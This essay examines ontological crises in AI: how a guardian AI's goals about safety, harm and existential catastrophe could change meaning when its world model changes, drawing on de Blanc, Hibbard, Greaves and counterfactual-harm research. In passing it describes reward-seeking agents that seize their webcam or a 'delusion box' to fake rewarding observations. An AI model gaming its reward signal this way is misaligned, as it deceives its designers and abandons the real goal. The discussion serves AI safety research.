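# How "safety" and "catastrophe" could change meaning when an AI's world model changes

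## World models, protective goals and changes of theory

An artificial agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its current theory of the world no longer contains. The standard statement of the problem is a short paper, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Most of its examples are toy problems, but the problem also applies to protective goals. An AI ordered to keep humanity safe from catastrophe would need some account of what a human being is, what it takes for one to survive, and how much world there is to lose. The AI could revise that account if it adopted a better physics or metaphysics, and the same words in its order might then apply to different things.

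### World model, ontology, utility function

A world model is an agent's internal account of what exists, how it behaves and what the agent's own actions will do. Researchers use the term more loosely in practice. Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that they apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model leaves most things out, as when a weather model represents pressure and moisture but not umbrellas.

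Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved under fairly strict assumptions that a capable agent must have a world model. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. The agent receives goals that string together up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success on each goal falls short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. An observer can estimate the transition probabilities just by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. For a transition with true probability P, the error is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P at one half, n at 51 and δ at 0.1, this bound is about 0.11, and it shrinks as the goals get longer. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability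 and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that randomise, though the reconstruction is less accurate.

The theorem doesn't establish which concepts the agent itself uses to describe the world. The mathematician chooses the states, and the proof shows that the agent's behaviour carries enough information to predict them. The entities, states and properties that the agent's world model uses are called the model's ontology. Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, an ontology covers what a system assumes to exist in some domain for some computational purpose, regardless of what ultimately exists. A program that warns of dangerous drug combinations can work with very little chemistry, while a program for synthesising the same drugs may have no concept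 of an interaction between them.

Good prediction does not guarantee a familiar ontology either. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets. Its predicted orbits were highly accurate, but tests of how it extrapolates found little sign of Newtonian mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which tries to explain this failure, reports that gravitational force did not emerge in the network's internal representations even with 20 billion tokens of training data. As far as anyone could tell, the network had no representation of gravity for a goal to refer to.

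A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. Pärnpuu's (2016) philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, uses utility functions as a general way to describe goals, whether a programmer writes them out or a network learns them from a reward signal. De Blanc defines a utility function as a function from the states of an ontology to the real numbers, so a state that the ontology cannot express gets no number.

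### Why a goal about the world needs an ontology

Defining the goal over the agent's sensory input could avoid this problem, because the input remains the same kind of thing whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, works this way and maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about changes in its surroundings, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, which the agent may find ways to manipulate. *Ontology identification*, an article on the wiki Arbital that Pärnpuu credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example. An agent of this kind set to obtain pictures of diamonds through its webcam has an incentive to seize the webcam and feed it pictures, which it can do without producing any diamonds.

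Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts from a similar worry. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" with which an agent can rewrite its own observations, and had argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it, since the box delivers the maximum reward at every step and honest work does not. Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. He gives his dogs as an example. They are out of sight and silent, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges them reasonably happy on the strength of his mental model. Formally, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

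u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where q is the most probable model given h, and the sum runs over the possible histories z of the model's hidden internal states. The term u_q has to mention those internal states, and at design time nobody knows what they will be.

So the designer has to supply specifications, which are descriptions that should match something in whatever model the agent learns. This is easy for chess, because the designer knows the whole environment and can write the goal in its terms. It is impossible for an environment that nobody knows anything about. Hibbard places the physical world between these two cases, since a designer can describe a particular person by name, address, photographs and recordings, and the agent can look for a match. He expects this to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world, though he argues from two simple examples and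 offers no general proof. If nothing in the learned model fits the description, the agent fails or keeps searching.

### The guardian AI

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence, far more capable than any human, that protects humanity from catastrophe. It is assumed to be aligned, meaning that it pursues the goal its makers intended. Nobody has built one, but several people have proposed something like it. Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, considered a mildly superhuman system with surveillance powers that would hold back more radical AI until people understood it better. Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a narrower role, in which the system would stop invasions, large-scale bioterror and rival superintelligences but leave ordinary crime to states. Neyman would prefer that its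 founding rules not name the United States and China, since they may not be important in a hundred years. This precaution is sensible but hard to extend, because the rules still need some term for the beings under protection and for what counts as losing them. Assuming that the system is competent and aligned makes it possible to examine the problems those terms could cause separately from failures of competence or alignment.

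### Three things that can change with a theory

Suppose designers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They define the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then discovers nuclear physics.

The AI learns that carbon-14, whose nuclei have eight neutrons, decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years, so a diamond made of it slowly degrades. This is ordinary learning that changes some of the AI's predictions, and its goal can stay the same.

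The AI also has to decide what "carbon" covers. The old model treated carbon as a basic kind of object. The new one contains nuclei with six protons and varying numbers of neutrons, and carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as the common isotope but weighs more. Although a given lump hasn't changed, whether it counts as diamond now depends on which isotopes the AI counts as carbon, a choice it didn't face under the old model.

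Finally, there is the matter of worth. Having ruled that carbon-14 diamond is diamond, the AI might still rate it below the ordinary kind.

Only the change in what "carbon" covers is a rereading, which happens when a new theory changes what a word picks out while the events stay the same. For a guardian AI, a higher estimate of the risk of an asteroid strike would be a new prediction, and a decision to give less weight to distant generations would be a new valuation. It would be a rereading if a new theory led the guardian to reclassify an event from everyone's death to survival, with every physical detail unchanged. Theories of reference differ on whether "survival" would then have acquired a new meaning or had this one all along. Either way, the guardian's conduct depends on which states its utility function counts as survival.

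Reinterpreting a word can change what is valued, because anything the word newly covers inherits the value attached to it. *Ontology identification* illustrates this with chimpanzees. Someone who has always valued whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and tries to redefine "person" in terms of parts such as a certain amount of frontal cortex, the ability to plan, empathy and recursive language. Chimpanzees have some of these and lack others. Any definition in these terms includes or excludes them, so whoever writes it takes a position on how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing.

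### Reduction, elimination and enlargement

Theories replace one another in different ways, and a goal that comes through one sort of replacement may not come through another.

In a reduction, something turns out to consist of something more basic, as when scientists found that heat is molecular motion. Philosophers of science describe the connection with bridge laws, which tie a term of the old theory to terms of the new, and Pärnpuu counts the molecular theory of heat among the easy cases. Temperature in a gas corresponds to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so an order to keep a room at 20 degrees keeps its meaning under the new theory. (Whether a thing deserves the same regard once people know what it consists of is a separate question about value.) Pain is a harder case because it may correspond to one physical state in a human and another in a chimpanzee, so that no single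 bridge law covers it. De Blanc imagines an agent that regulates temperature and defines it by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them.

In an elimination, the old thing turns out not to exist. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 list of the chemical elements included caloric, a weightless fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies into cold ones. Later physicists found no such fluid and dropped the concept. Read strictly, an order to let no caloric escape from a boiler therefore refers to nothing, but a sensible engineer would still insulate the boiler. The term "heat" survived the same scientific change, largely because it didn't carry caloric's specific claim about a fluid. Whether a case counts as reduction or elimination thus depends partly on how much of the old description one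 insists on.

Pärnpuu discusses warrantless goals, such as an order to find a sister who never existed, which are closely related to elimination. People can often salvage part of a goal that has lost its basis. In his example, a Christian who loses her faith may go on helping the poor for other reasons. An artificial agent may not adapt in this way. *Ontology identification* describes an agent that is meant to increase the amount of diamond, but whose hypotheses include only universes made of indivisible classical atoms. Experiments in quantum physics cannot convince this agent that its universe is not made of such atoms. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, itself built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and nobody can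 confidently predict what it would do in ours as a result.

In an enlargement, a new theory keeps the old objects and adds more around them. In the early twentieth century, many astronomers thought the Milky Way contained every star in the universe. In the mid-1920s, Edwin Hubble's observations of variable stars in the Andromeda nebula showed that it lay far outside the Milky Way, which is now known to be one of at least hundreds of billions of galaxies. "The Sun" and "the Milky Way" still referred to the same things, so astronomers needed no bridge law to translate them. But words of quantity such as "all", "only", "last" and "the whole" now applied to a much larger universe. The death of every star in the Milky Way, which would once have meant the death of every star, would now count as a local loss. Extinction and catastrophe are difficult to define without such words, so an enlargement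 can change what they mean too.

### What a designer would have to foresee

Before switching on a guardian AI, someone might want assurance about what "catastrophe" would come to mean to it. They would face a three-part question.

The history of physics suggests that future theories are hard to predict. As *ontology identification* points out, humans have known about quantum fields for less than a century. Pärnpuu adds that the learning ability that makes an agent useful also leads it to models its designers could not anticipate. The problem can arise even without new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds a new theory of matter. The goal then has to be located again in the new representation.

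*Ontology identification* treats predicting how the old terms will be mapped onto the new theory as an open problem in the general case, with no candidate formula. De Blanc offered a method for small, finite models but admitted it was ad hoc. The agent could ask its programmers whenever it is unsure, but only if it can find them. If its instructions describe programmers as beings made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer tell whom to ask.

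A person could know the new physics and every candidate mapping and still be unable to predict how the result will be valued, including whether a carbon-14 diamond is worth making. Chimpanzees suggest that more science will not always help, since people can agree about what a chimpanzee's brain contains and what the animal can do, and still disagree about how much the animal matters.

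## What safety, harm and existential catastrophe are taken to mean

Designers of a guardian AI could choose among several published definitions of catastrophe. Philosophers wrote these definitions for human readers, who use a shared, rough picture of the world to fill in whatever the wording leaves open. A guardian that changed its world model might fill the same gaps differently.

### The main definitions

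The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in a 2002 paper. He called a risk existential if its bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of his examples was that we might live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic and lasting loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development". Other authors usually cite this version. The word "premature" allows for the fact that extinction has to come eventually, and "desirable" makes the definition depend on a value judgement.

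Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested Bostrom's definition on a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth. If nobody can ever escape, the definition places the catastrophe at the takeover. That seems right, even if people live under the regime for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills them. Suppose instead that there is a slight chance of escape. If people later got free, it would be odd to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, because the loss would not have been permanent. It would also be odd to deny that it was one, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other existential catastrophe.

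They argued that the problem arises because potential comes in degrees. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. On this definition, the takeover is one catastrophe, and later losing the remaining hope of escape would be another.

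Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) again defines existential catastrophe in terms of potential, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's definition. Ord's definition doesn't need to mention extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential, and he uses "humanity" as shorthand for something close to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life".

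Greaves prefers to work with expected value. An event counts, on her definition, if it lowers humanity's expected value by a large fraction and the loss is permanent. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, an event C meets this condition if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α · (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is value and p is the set of probabilities that the available evidence supports, while p_C is p adjusted by supposing that C happens, and p_X is p adjusted by supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. The bracket on the right is therefore the value lost through immediate extinction, which is the unit of measurement. Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%. If the future is worth 100 units more than immediate extinction, and a dictatorial takeover would reduce that to 5, the loss is 95% and the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either value of α.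 The method assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves acknowledges that some theories of value deny this and would need another benchmark.

In a 2025 paper on AI, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne define existential risk differently. According to Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, they equate it with the "risk that humanity does not survive", and they count near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways of not surviving. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "survive" a long way, since billions of people could be alive and well even though humanity had not survived in this sense.

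*Democratising Risk*, a chapter critical of the whole approach, describes Bostrom's definitions and related ones based on expected value as still the most popular. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the definitions agree on most cases, which is plausible as long as everyone applies them to the same picture of the world.

### The terms that depend on a theory

Greaves takes **"humanity"** to mean "Earth-originating intelligent sentient life". This could include a new species descended from ours or settlers on other planets, but not unrelated aliens. Because the definition depends on origin, it assumes that "Earth" names one place with one history and that people can tell a descendant from a replacement. Sauchelli complains that writers on existential risk rarely specify what they mean by "humanity", and argues that the answer depends on what kind of thing a person is.

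**Destroy.** "Destruction", "annihilation" and "extinction" all suggest that humanity stops existing at some moment. Biology has a clear test for this, that a species is extinct when its last member dies, but the test works only if people are organisms. The qualifier "premature" also depends on cosmology. Greaves points out that humanity cannot outlast the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy is left, and that dying out then would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Extinction at any time would count as premature if physicists found a way around that limit, while the discovery of an earlier limit would show that some extinctions that now look premature were unavoidable.

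**Permanent.** Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, who all live in torment. They leave no descendants, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, yet many people would want to distinguish this case from a permanent loss. One way is to check, at every later time, whether most of the value from that time onwards has been lost, which is not the case after 2200. This test works if history runs along a single line, so that there is one answer to what happens from a given time onwards.

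**Potential.** The obvious reading of humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, extinction would not lower humanity's potential at all, because, as Greaves notes, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. This is extremely improbable, but it is possible. Someone who held the obvious reading and then learned this physics would have to stop classifying extinction as an existential catastrophe, although nothing about extinction itself had changed. This is a rereading in the full sense, and it requires only physics that scientists already accept.

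Greaves argues that counting only realistic possibilities leads back to expected value, because "realistic" must then mean "probable enough". She also considers defining potential as the expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. That would leave out many of the scenarios that people worry about, such as a permanent dictatorship, where nobody expects humanity to act well.

The term "expected value" replaces possibilities with probabilities, which need a source. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. If these are the chances given by fundamental physics, and fundamental physics is deterministic, then the actual future always had a probability of 1. No event could reduce expected value, so there could be no existential catastrophes.

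Greaves considers two solutions. The first is to use the chances found in higher-level theories. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whether or not physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy could sensibly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many higher-level theories, from chemistry to social science, and somebody would have to decide which of them determines the chance of a catastrophe. Greaves leans towards the second solution, which is to use evidential probabilities, the degrees to which a body of evidence supports each possibility. These also work under determinism, but they depend on who is judging and when, and a guardian's evidence would change whenever it made a discovery.

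If the definition simply conditions on an event (updates the probabilities as one would on learning of it), a discovery can itself qualify as an existential catastrophe. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes for a successful revolt. When the public finds out, the future looks far worse given the new evidence, so the discovery qualifies. Greaves avoids this result with an operation called counterfactual imaging. This means considering how things would go if the discovery happened, while holding fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. Finding out that the dictatorship is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the takeover still counts as the catastrophe, rather than the discovery.

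The choice between conditioning and imaging would also matter to a guardian that learned a more pessimistic cosmology. Under conditioning, the discovery itself could count as a catastrophe. Greaves doubts that this would misdirect anyone's efforts, because there is probably no way to make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Imaging still gives the more sensible description.

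A **large fraction** must be a fraction of some total. Greaves uses the difference between the value of humanity's prospects and the value of immediate extinction, which excludes the happiness of distant aliens. Subtracting one value from the other requires both to be finite, or at least comparable, and either condition could fail in an infinite universe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's use of **"survive"** depends on the same assumptions as "humanity" and "destroy". Because they include autonomy, it also depends on a distinction between people's own decisions and control from outside. Beings who discovered that outsiders had designed their world might wonder whether they had always been controlled from outside.

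### Harm as a comparison

A guardian should also avoid harms smaller than extinction, so it would need some notion of ordinary harm. The leading definition, the counterfactual comparative account, again compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it.

Applying this account requires working out what would have happened under a different action, usually with a causal model. A causal model consists of a list of variables, the values each can take, and equations that determine each variable's value from the others and from background factors. To model a different action, one changes the value of the action variable and recalculates every variable that depends on it.

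Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, used such models to turn the account into a number. (Jonathan Richens later worked on the theorem that capable agents contain world models.) Leaving out some detail, the harm that an action a does, given that outcome y followed, is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* would have followed ā | a, y) · max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

where U is the affected person's utility, ā is a default action that serves as the baseline, and the sum runs over the outcomes y* that ā might have produced. Because of the "max", the formula counts only those cases in which the person would have done better under the default. The opposite cases go into a separate measure of benefit.

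Their main example concerns a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rate is the same for both treatments, so a doctor who looked only at survival rates would have no reason to prefer either.

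The two treatments differ in which patients die. Richens and colleagues assume that robustness to the disease, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are independent. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be both resistant to it and not robust, and so would have died without treatment too. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 were robust and would have recovered without treatment. The figures per 1,000 patients are as follows.

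| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0 | 300 | 400 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is why their survival rates are the same.

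No clinical trial could have produced the figure of 100, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. A trial can establish that 500 in 1,000 survive without treatment and that 200 die with treatment 2. The harm would be 0 if the allergy affected only patients whom the disease would have killed, and 200 in 1,000 if it affected only patients who would have survived untreated. Both alternatives fit the trial results as well as the original assumption. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, there are environments that have the same outcome statistics for every action but differ in the expected harm of some action. So two world models can predict every experiment equally well and still give different values for the harm an action does.

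They also show that an agent trained only on outcomes cannot be relied on to avoid harm. For any objective that depends only on the context, the action and its outcome, there is some change in the environment after which the agent will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it retrains. They propose subtracting a penalty λh from the agent's utility, where λ sets how averse to harm the agent is. In a dose-response model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which they took from a meta-analysis of trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. The size of this improvement depends on the model's assumptions about how individual patients respond.

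### How the verdict depends on the model

The formula leaves the baseline open. Richens and colleagues regard this as an advantage because people already use different baselines for different questions. A passing stranger who doesn't treat a patient has failed to help, while a doctor who was supposed to give treatment 1 and gave nothing has done harm. For a guardian AI, the baseline could be a world where it stays idle or one where nobody built it, and the same action might look harmful against one baseline but not the other.

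*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. On its definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both this default and some alternative outcome that it replaced. Batman does not harm Robin by deciding against giving him a set of golf clubs that Robin had no reason to expect. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received clubs at the start of every season, the default is higher and the same decision harms him.

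Their definition also relies on a more elaborate notion of cause, and an example shows both why and how much depends on the choice of variables. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would otherwise have killed him hits his body. If a model's only variables are the heart attack, the cannonball hit and his death, the heart attack counts as harmless, because he dies with or without it. Beckers and colleagues add two variables, one for death by heart attack and one for death by cannonball. They can then hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. This kind of case could matter a good deal for a guardian. If it killed everyone an hour before an unstoppable asteroid struck, a simple comparison would put the harm at one hour of life.

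In another example from Beckers and colleagues, only the list of options changes. A self-driving car finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, less severely than a collision would have. The manufacturer's model gives the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence. In this model the car harms Bob but does not "strictly" harm him, a label that Beckers and colleagues reserve for cases in which the alternative would have been no worse for the victim. Bob thinks the model should include a third option, alerting him so that he could swerve round the obstacle. If he is right that he could have done so, the car did strictly harm him, even though the crash is the same in both models. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute. A causal model on its own does not determine a unique verdict, they say, but it does make the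 source of the disagreement explicit.

The two groups disagree about which definition is better. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is whatever medical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them can never do harm, even when the drug causes a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that "no treatment" would be the natural choice in that case. They also offer a counterexample to the definition from Beckers and colleagues, in which an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. The soldier would have died either way, because a second sniper would have shot him if the officer had tried. But that definition permits holding fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't fire, in which case the rescue would have succeeded. The officer's inaction therefore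 counts as harm, which seems wrong.

Simple comparison handles the soldier case better and the Batman case worse, unless one also specifies which causal routes count, as Richens and colleagues allow. Either way, someone has to supply the variables, the utilities and a baseline before anyone can judge whether there was harm. A change of world model can alter the variables without anyone intending it. Bob's third option was familiar but left out by the manufacturer, whereas a new theory could equally add an option or outcome that nobody had thought of.

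### Safety

Safety can mean freedom from a stated set of harms. In practice, a situation is safe with respect to a set of harms if the chance that any of them occurs is below some limit. The set needs to be stated because nothing is safe in every respect. A toy may pose little risk of choking but still catch fire easily. For a guardian AI, the set might consist of the existential catastrophes and some lesser harms, such as mass killing or the loss of political freedom.

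Under this definition of safety, the guardian needs a world model both to determine which events are harms and to estimate how likely each one is. A rereading changes which events count as harms. The guardian could then report that humanity had become safe, or had never been safe, when only its theory had changed.

Four imagined cases put these definitions under strain, each through a different change in the picture of the world:

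- **Scanning:** a machine scans everyone's brain, destroying it in the process, and a computer then runs the results as software.
- **Branching:** humanity dies out in most of the branches of a quantum universe, as weighted by measure (the weight that quantum mechanics gives to each branch), and lives on in the rest.
- **Infinity:** the Earth and everyone on it perish in an infinite universe.
- **Simulation:** humanity lives in a simulation, and its operators switch it off.

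## Translating a goal into a new world model

In any of these four cases, a guardian AI's utility function would be defined on the states of its old model, but the AI would now describe the world with a new model. De Blanc proposed a mechanical method for translating the function from one to the other. The method works only for small models, but it is specific enough to try on a protective goal. The result depends on engineering details that few designers would regard as moral choices.

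### De Blanc's method

The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends only on the new state. Both the move and the reading can involve chance.

The model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and an output matrix A, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc writes T₀ˣ and A₀ for the old model and T₁ˣ and A₁ for the new one. Both models have the same available actions and possible readings, because he treats these as fixed features of the agent's body.

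To move a utility function U from the old model to the new one, he looks for a translation map φ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The agent then values a new state at the average of the old utilities under that distribution. This new utility function is written U∘φ, meaning φ followed by U.

De Blanc requires φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if the models are nearly the same, φ should come close to that pairing. He expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality.

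He therefore searches for both φ and a second map, φ⁻¹, which takes old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other, a condition computer scientists call bisimulation. Translating a new state into old terms with φ, applying T₀ˣ, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give nearly the same prediction for action x as applying T₁ˣ directly. The same should hold in the other direction. The models should also agree about sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

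The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how badly a distribution Q predicts outcomes that really follow P. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. De Blanc adds up the divergences for every column of the matrices and chooses the two maps that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(His printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which would mean multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. His explanation in words gives the version above.)

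### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

He used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. It found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

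| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each end of the corridor in the old model corresponds to the same end in the new one, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The translated goal gives the right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

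De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is fair for the old cells, which return to themselves with probability at least 0.85, but too generous for the new middle cell, which returns to itself with probability only 0.28 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. The translation preserved the goal because the goal concerned an end cell, which the agent's sensors can identify. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell, the translation would have given half a point for standing in the middle.

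### People in storage

An equally small example can illustrate a protective goal. Suppose the old model has two states, "alive" and "dead", which describe humanity. The old utility function assigns 1 to "alive" and 0 to "dead". A sensor registers signs of life in the first state and nothing in the second. The agent can wait or press a button, and in the old model neither action changes the state. The new model adds a third state, "stored", in which a machine holds a complete scan of every person but isn't running any of the scans. The sensor registers nothing from stored people. Waiting leaves them stored, while pressing the button brings them back to life.

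Let both maps send "alive" to "alive", and let φ send "dead" to "dead". Two numbers remain. One is p, the weight of "alive" when φ translates "stored", and the other is q, the weight of "stored" when φ⁻¹ translates the old "dead". Since nothing in either model happens by chance, each divergence is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the translated model gives to what actually happens. The total is

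−2 ln(1 − p) − ln p − 3 ln(1 − q) − ln q − ln(1 − pq).

The silent sensor contributes one of the two ln(1 − p) terms, because in the old model only dead people give a silent reading. Waiting contributes the other. Stored people stay stored if the agent waits, and the old model can reproduce this only through "dead", the only old state that φ⁻¹ ever translates as "stored". The button contributes ln p, which favors a larger p. Nothing in the old model revives the dead, so it can predict a recovery only to the extent that stored people are treated as alive. The final term moves the minimum from exactly p = 1/3 and q = 1/4 to about p = 0.315 and q = 0.235.

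So the guardian values a stored humanity at a little under a third of a living one. If it had to choose humanity's final state, it would choose certain storage over a 30% chance of survival, but not over a 35% chance. That fraction isn't based on anyone's view about the value of stored people. It also isn't the guardian's estimate of the probability that they are alive, because the guardian knows exactly what state they are in.

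The method cannot give a weight of 0 or 1 here, although people who argue about whether a stored person is alive mostly defend one of those two answers. A weight of 0 would make recovery impossible in the translated model, and a weight of 1 would make the sensor's silence impossible. Either would make the total infinite.

Small changes to the equipment move the weight a long way.

| Equipment | Weight of "alive" in "stored" |
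|---|---|
| One way to wait, one button | 0.32 |
| Two identical ways to wait, one button | 0.22 |
| One way to wait, two identical buttons | 0.76 |
| One button, no way to wait | 0.50 |
| One way to wait, no button | 0 |
| One way to wait, one button, and a sensor that also registers stored people | 1 |

The second button does exactly what the first does, so it gives the guardian no new powers. It matters only because the formula adds up errors over actions and therefore counts recovery twice. The best solution then changes so that the old "alive" partly covers "stored". There is a worse local minimum at 0.49, where a hill-climbing program could get stuck. At 0.76, the guardian would put everyone into storage rather than accept a 70% chance that they survive.

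An error of this sort could be hard to notice. Pärnpuu reproduces a 2011 list by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong of what an ontological crisis might do to a utility function. Armstrong saw no danger in an AI that finds the world incomprehensible. He rated the danger highest where the crisis adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would struggle to detect the change. A guardian with the wrong weight for "stored" would behave normally until storage became possible.

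### Objections to the method

An agent may not need to build φ from scratch, because the evidence that leads it to a new theory often shows how the old quantities fit into that theory. Special relativity, for example, replaced the old rule for adding velocities with one that gives almost the same answers at low speeds, so a physicist who accepted it already knew how to reinterpret old measurements. An agent could use such knowledge instead of matching matrices. This is a good objection where a new theory refines old quantities, but it doesn't help much with storage, since the guardian could know everything about how the machine works and still have no value for p.

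Another objection is that φ can erase small differences that matter to the agent. Suppose an old model records a reservoir's level in whole metres, a new one records it in centimetres, and the agent wants the level as high as possible. If φ rounds down, every level from 3.00 to 3.99 metres has the same utility, so the agent has no reason to pump water unless it can raise the level to 4 metres. De Blanc's maps can avoid these jumps in utility because they are stochastic. For example, if the four old corridor cells had utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new cells would get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4.

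Averaging is only one way to fill a gap. The agent could instead consider every new utility function that agrees with the old one on average, and choose among them by further standards, such as preferring simple functions or functions that give similar states similar utilities. The designers would have to supply these standards. An agent that they taught to be cautious with one resource will not automatically be cautious with another it discovers later.

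De Blanc acknowledges that the computation is intractable for large models, and he leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and new sensors or motors. New sensors or motors are a serious problem for a guardian because only shared readings and actions connect the two models, and a guardian would presumably build better instruments. He also imagines that programmers would translate the utility function into every candidate ontology before switching the agent on. They could do this only if they could describe all the candidates in advance, perhaps as members of one mathematical family.

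### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

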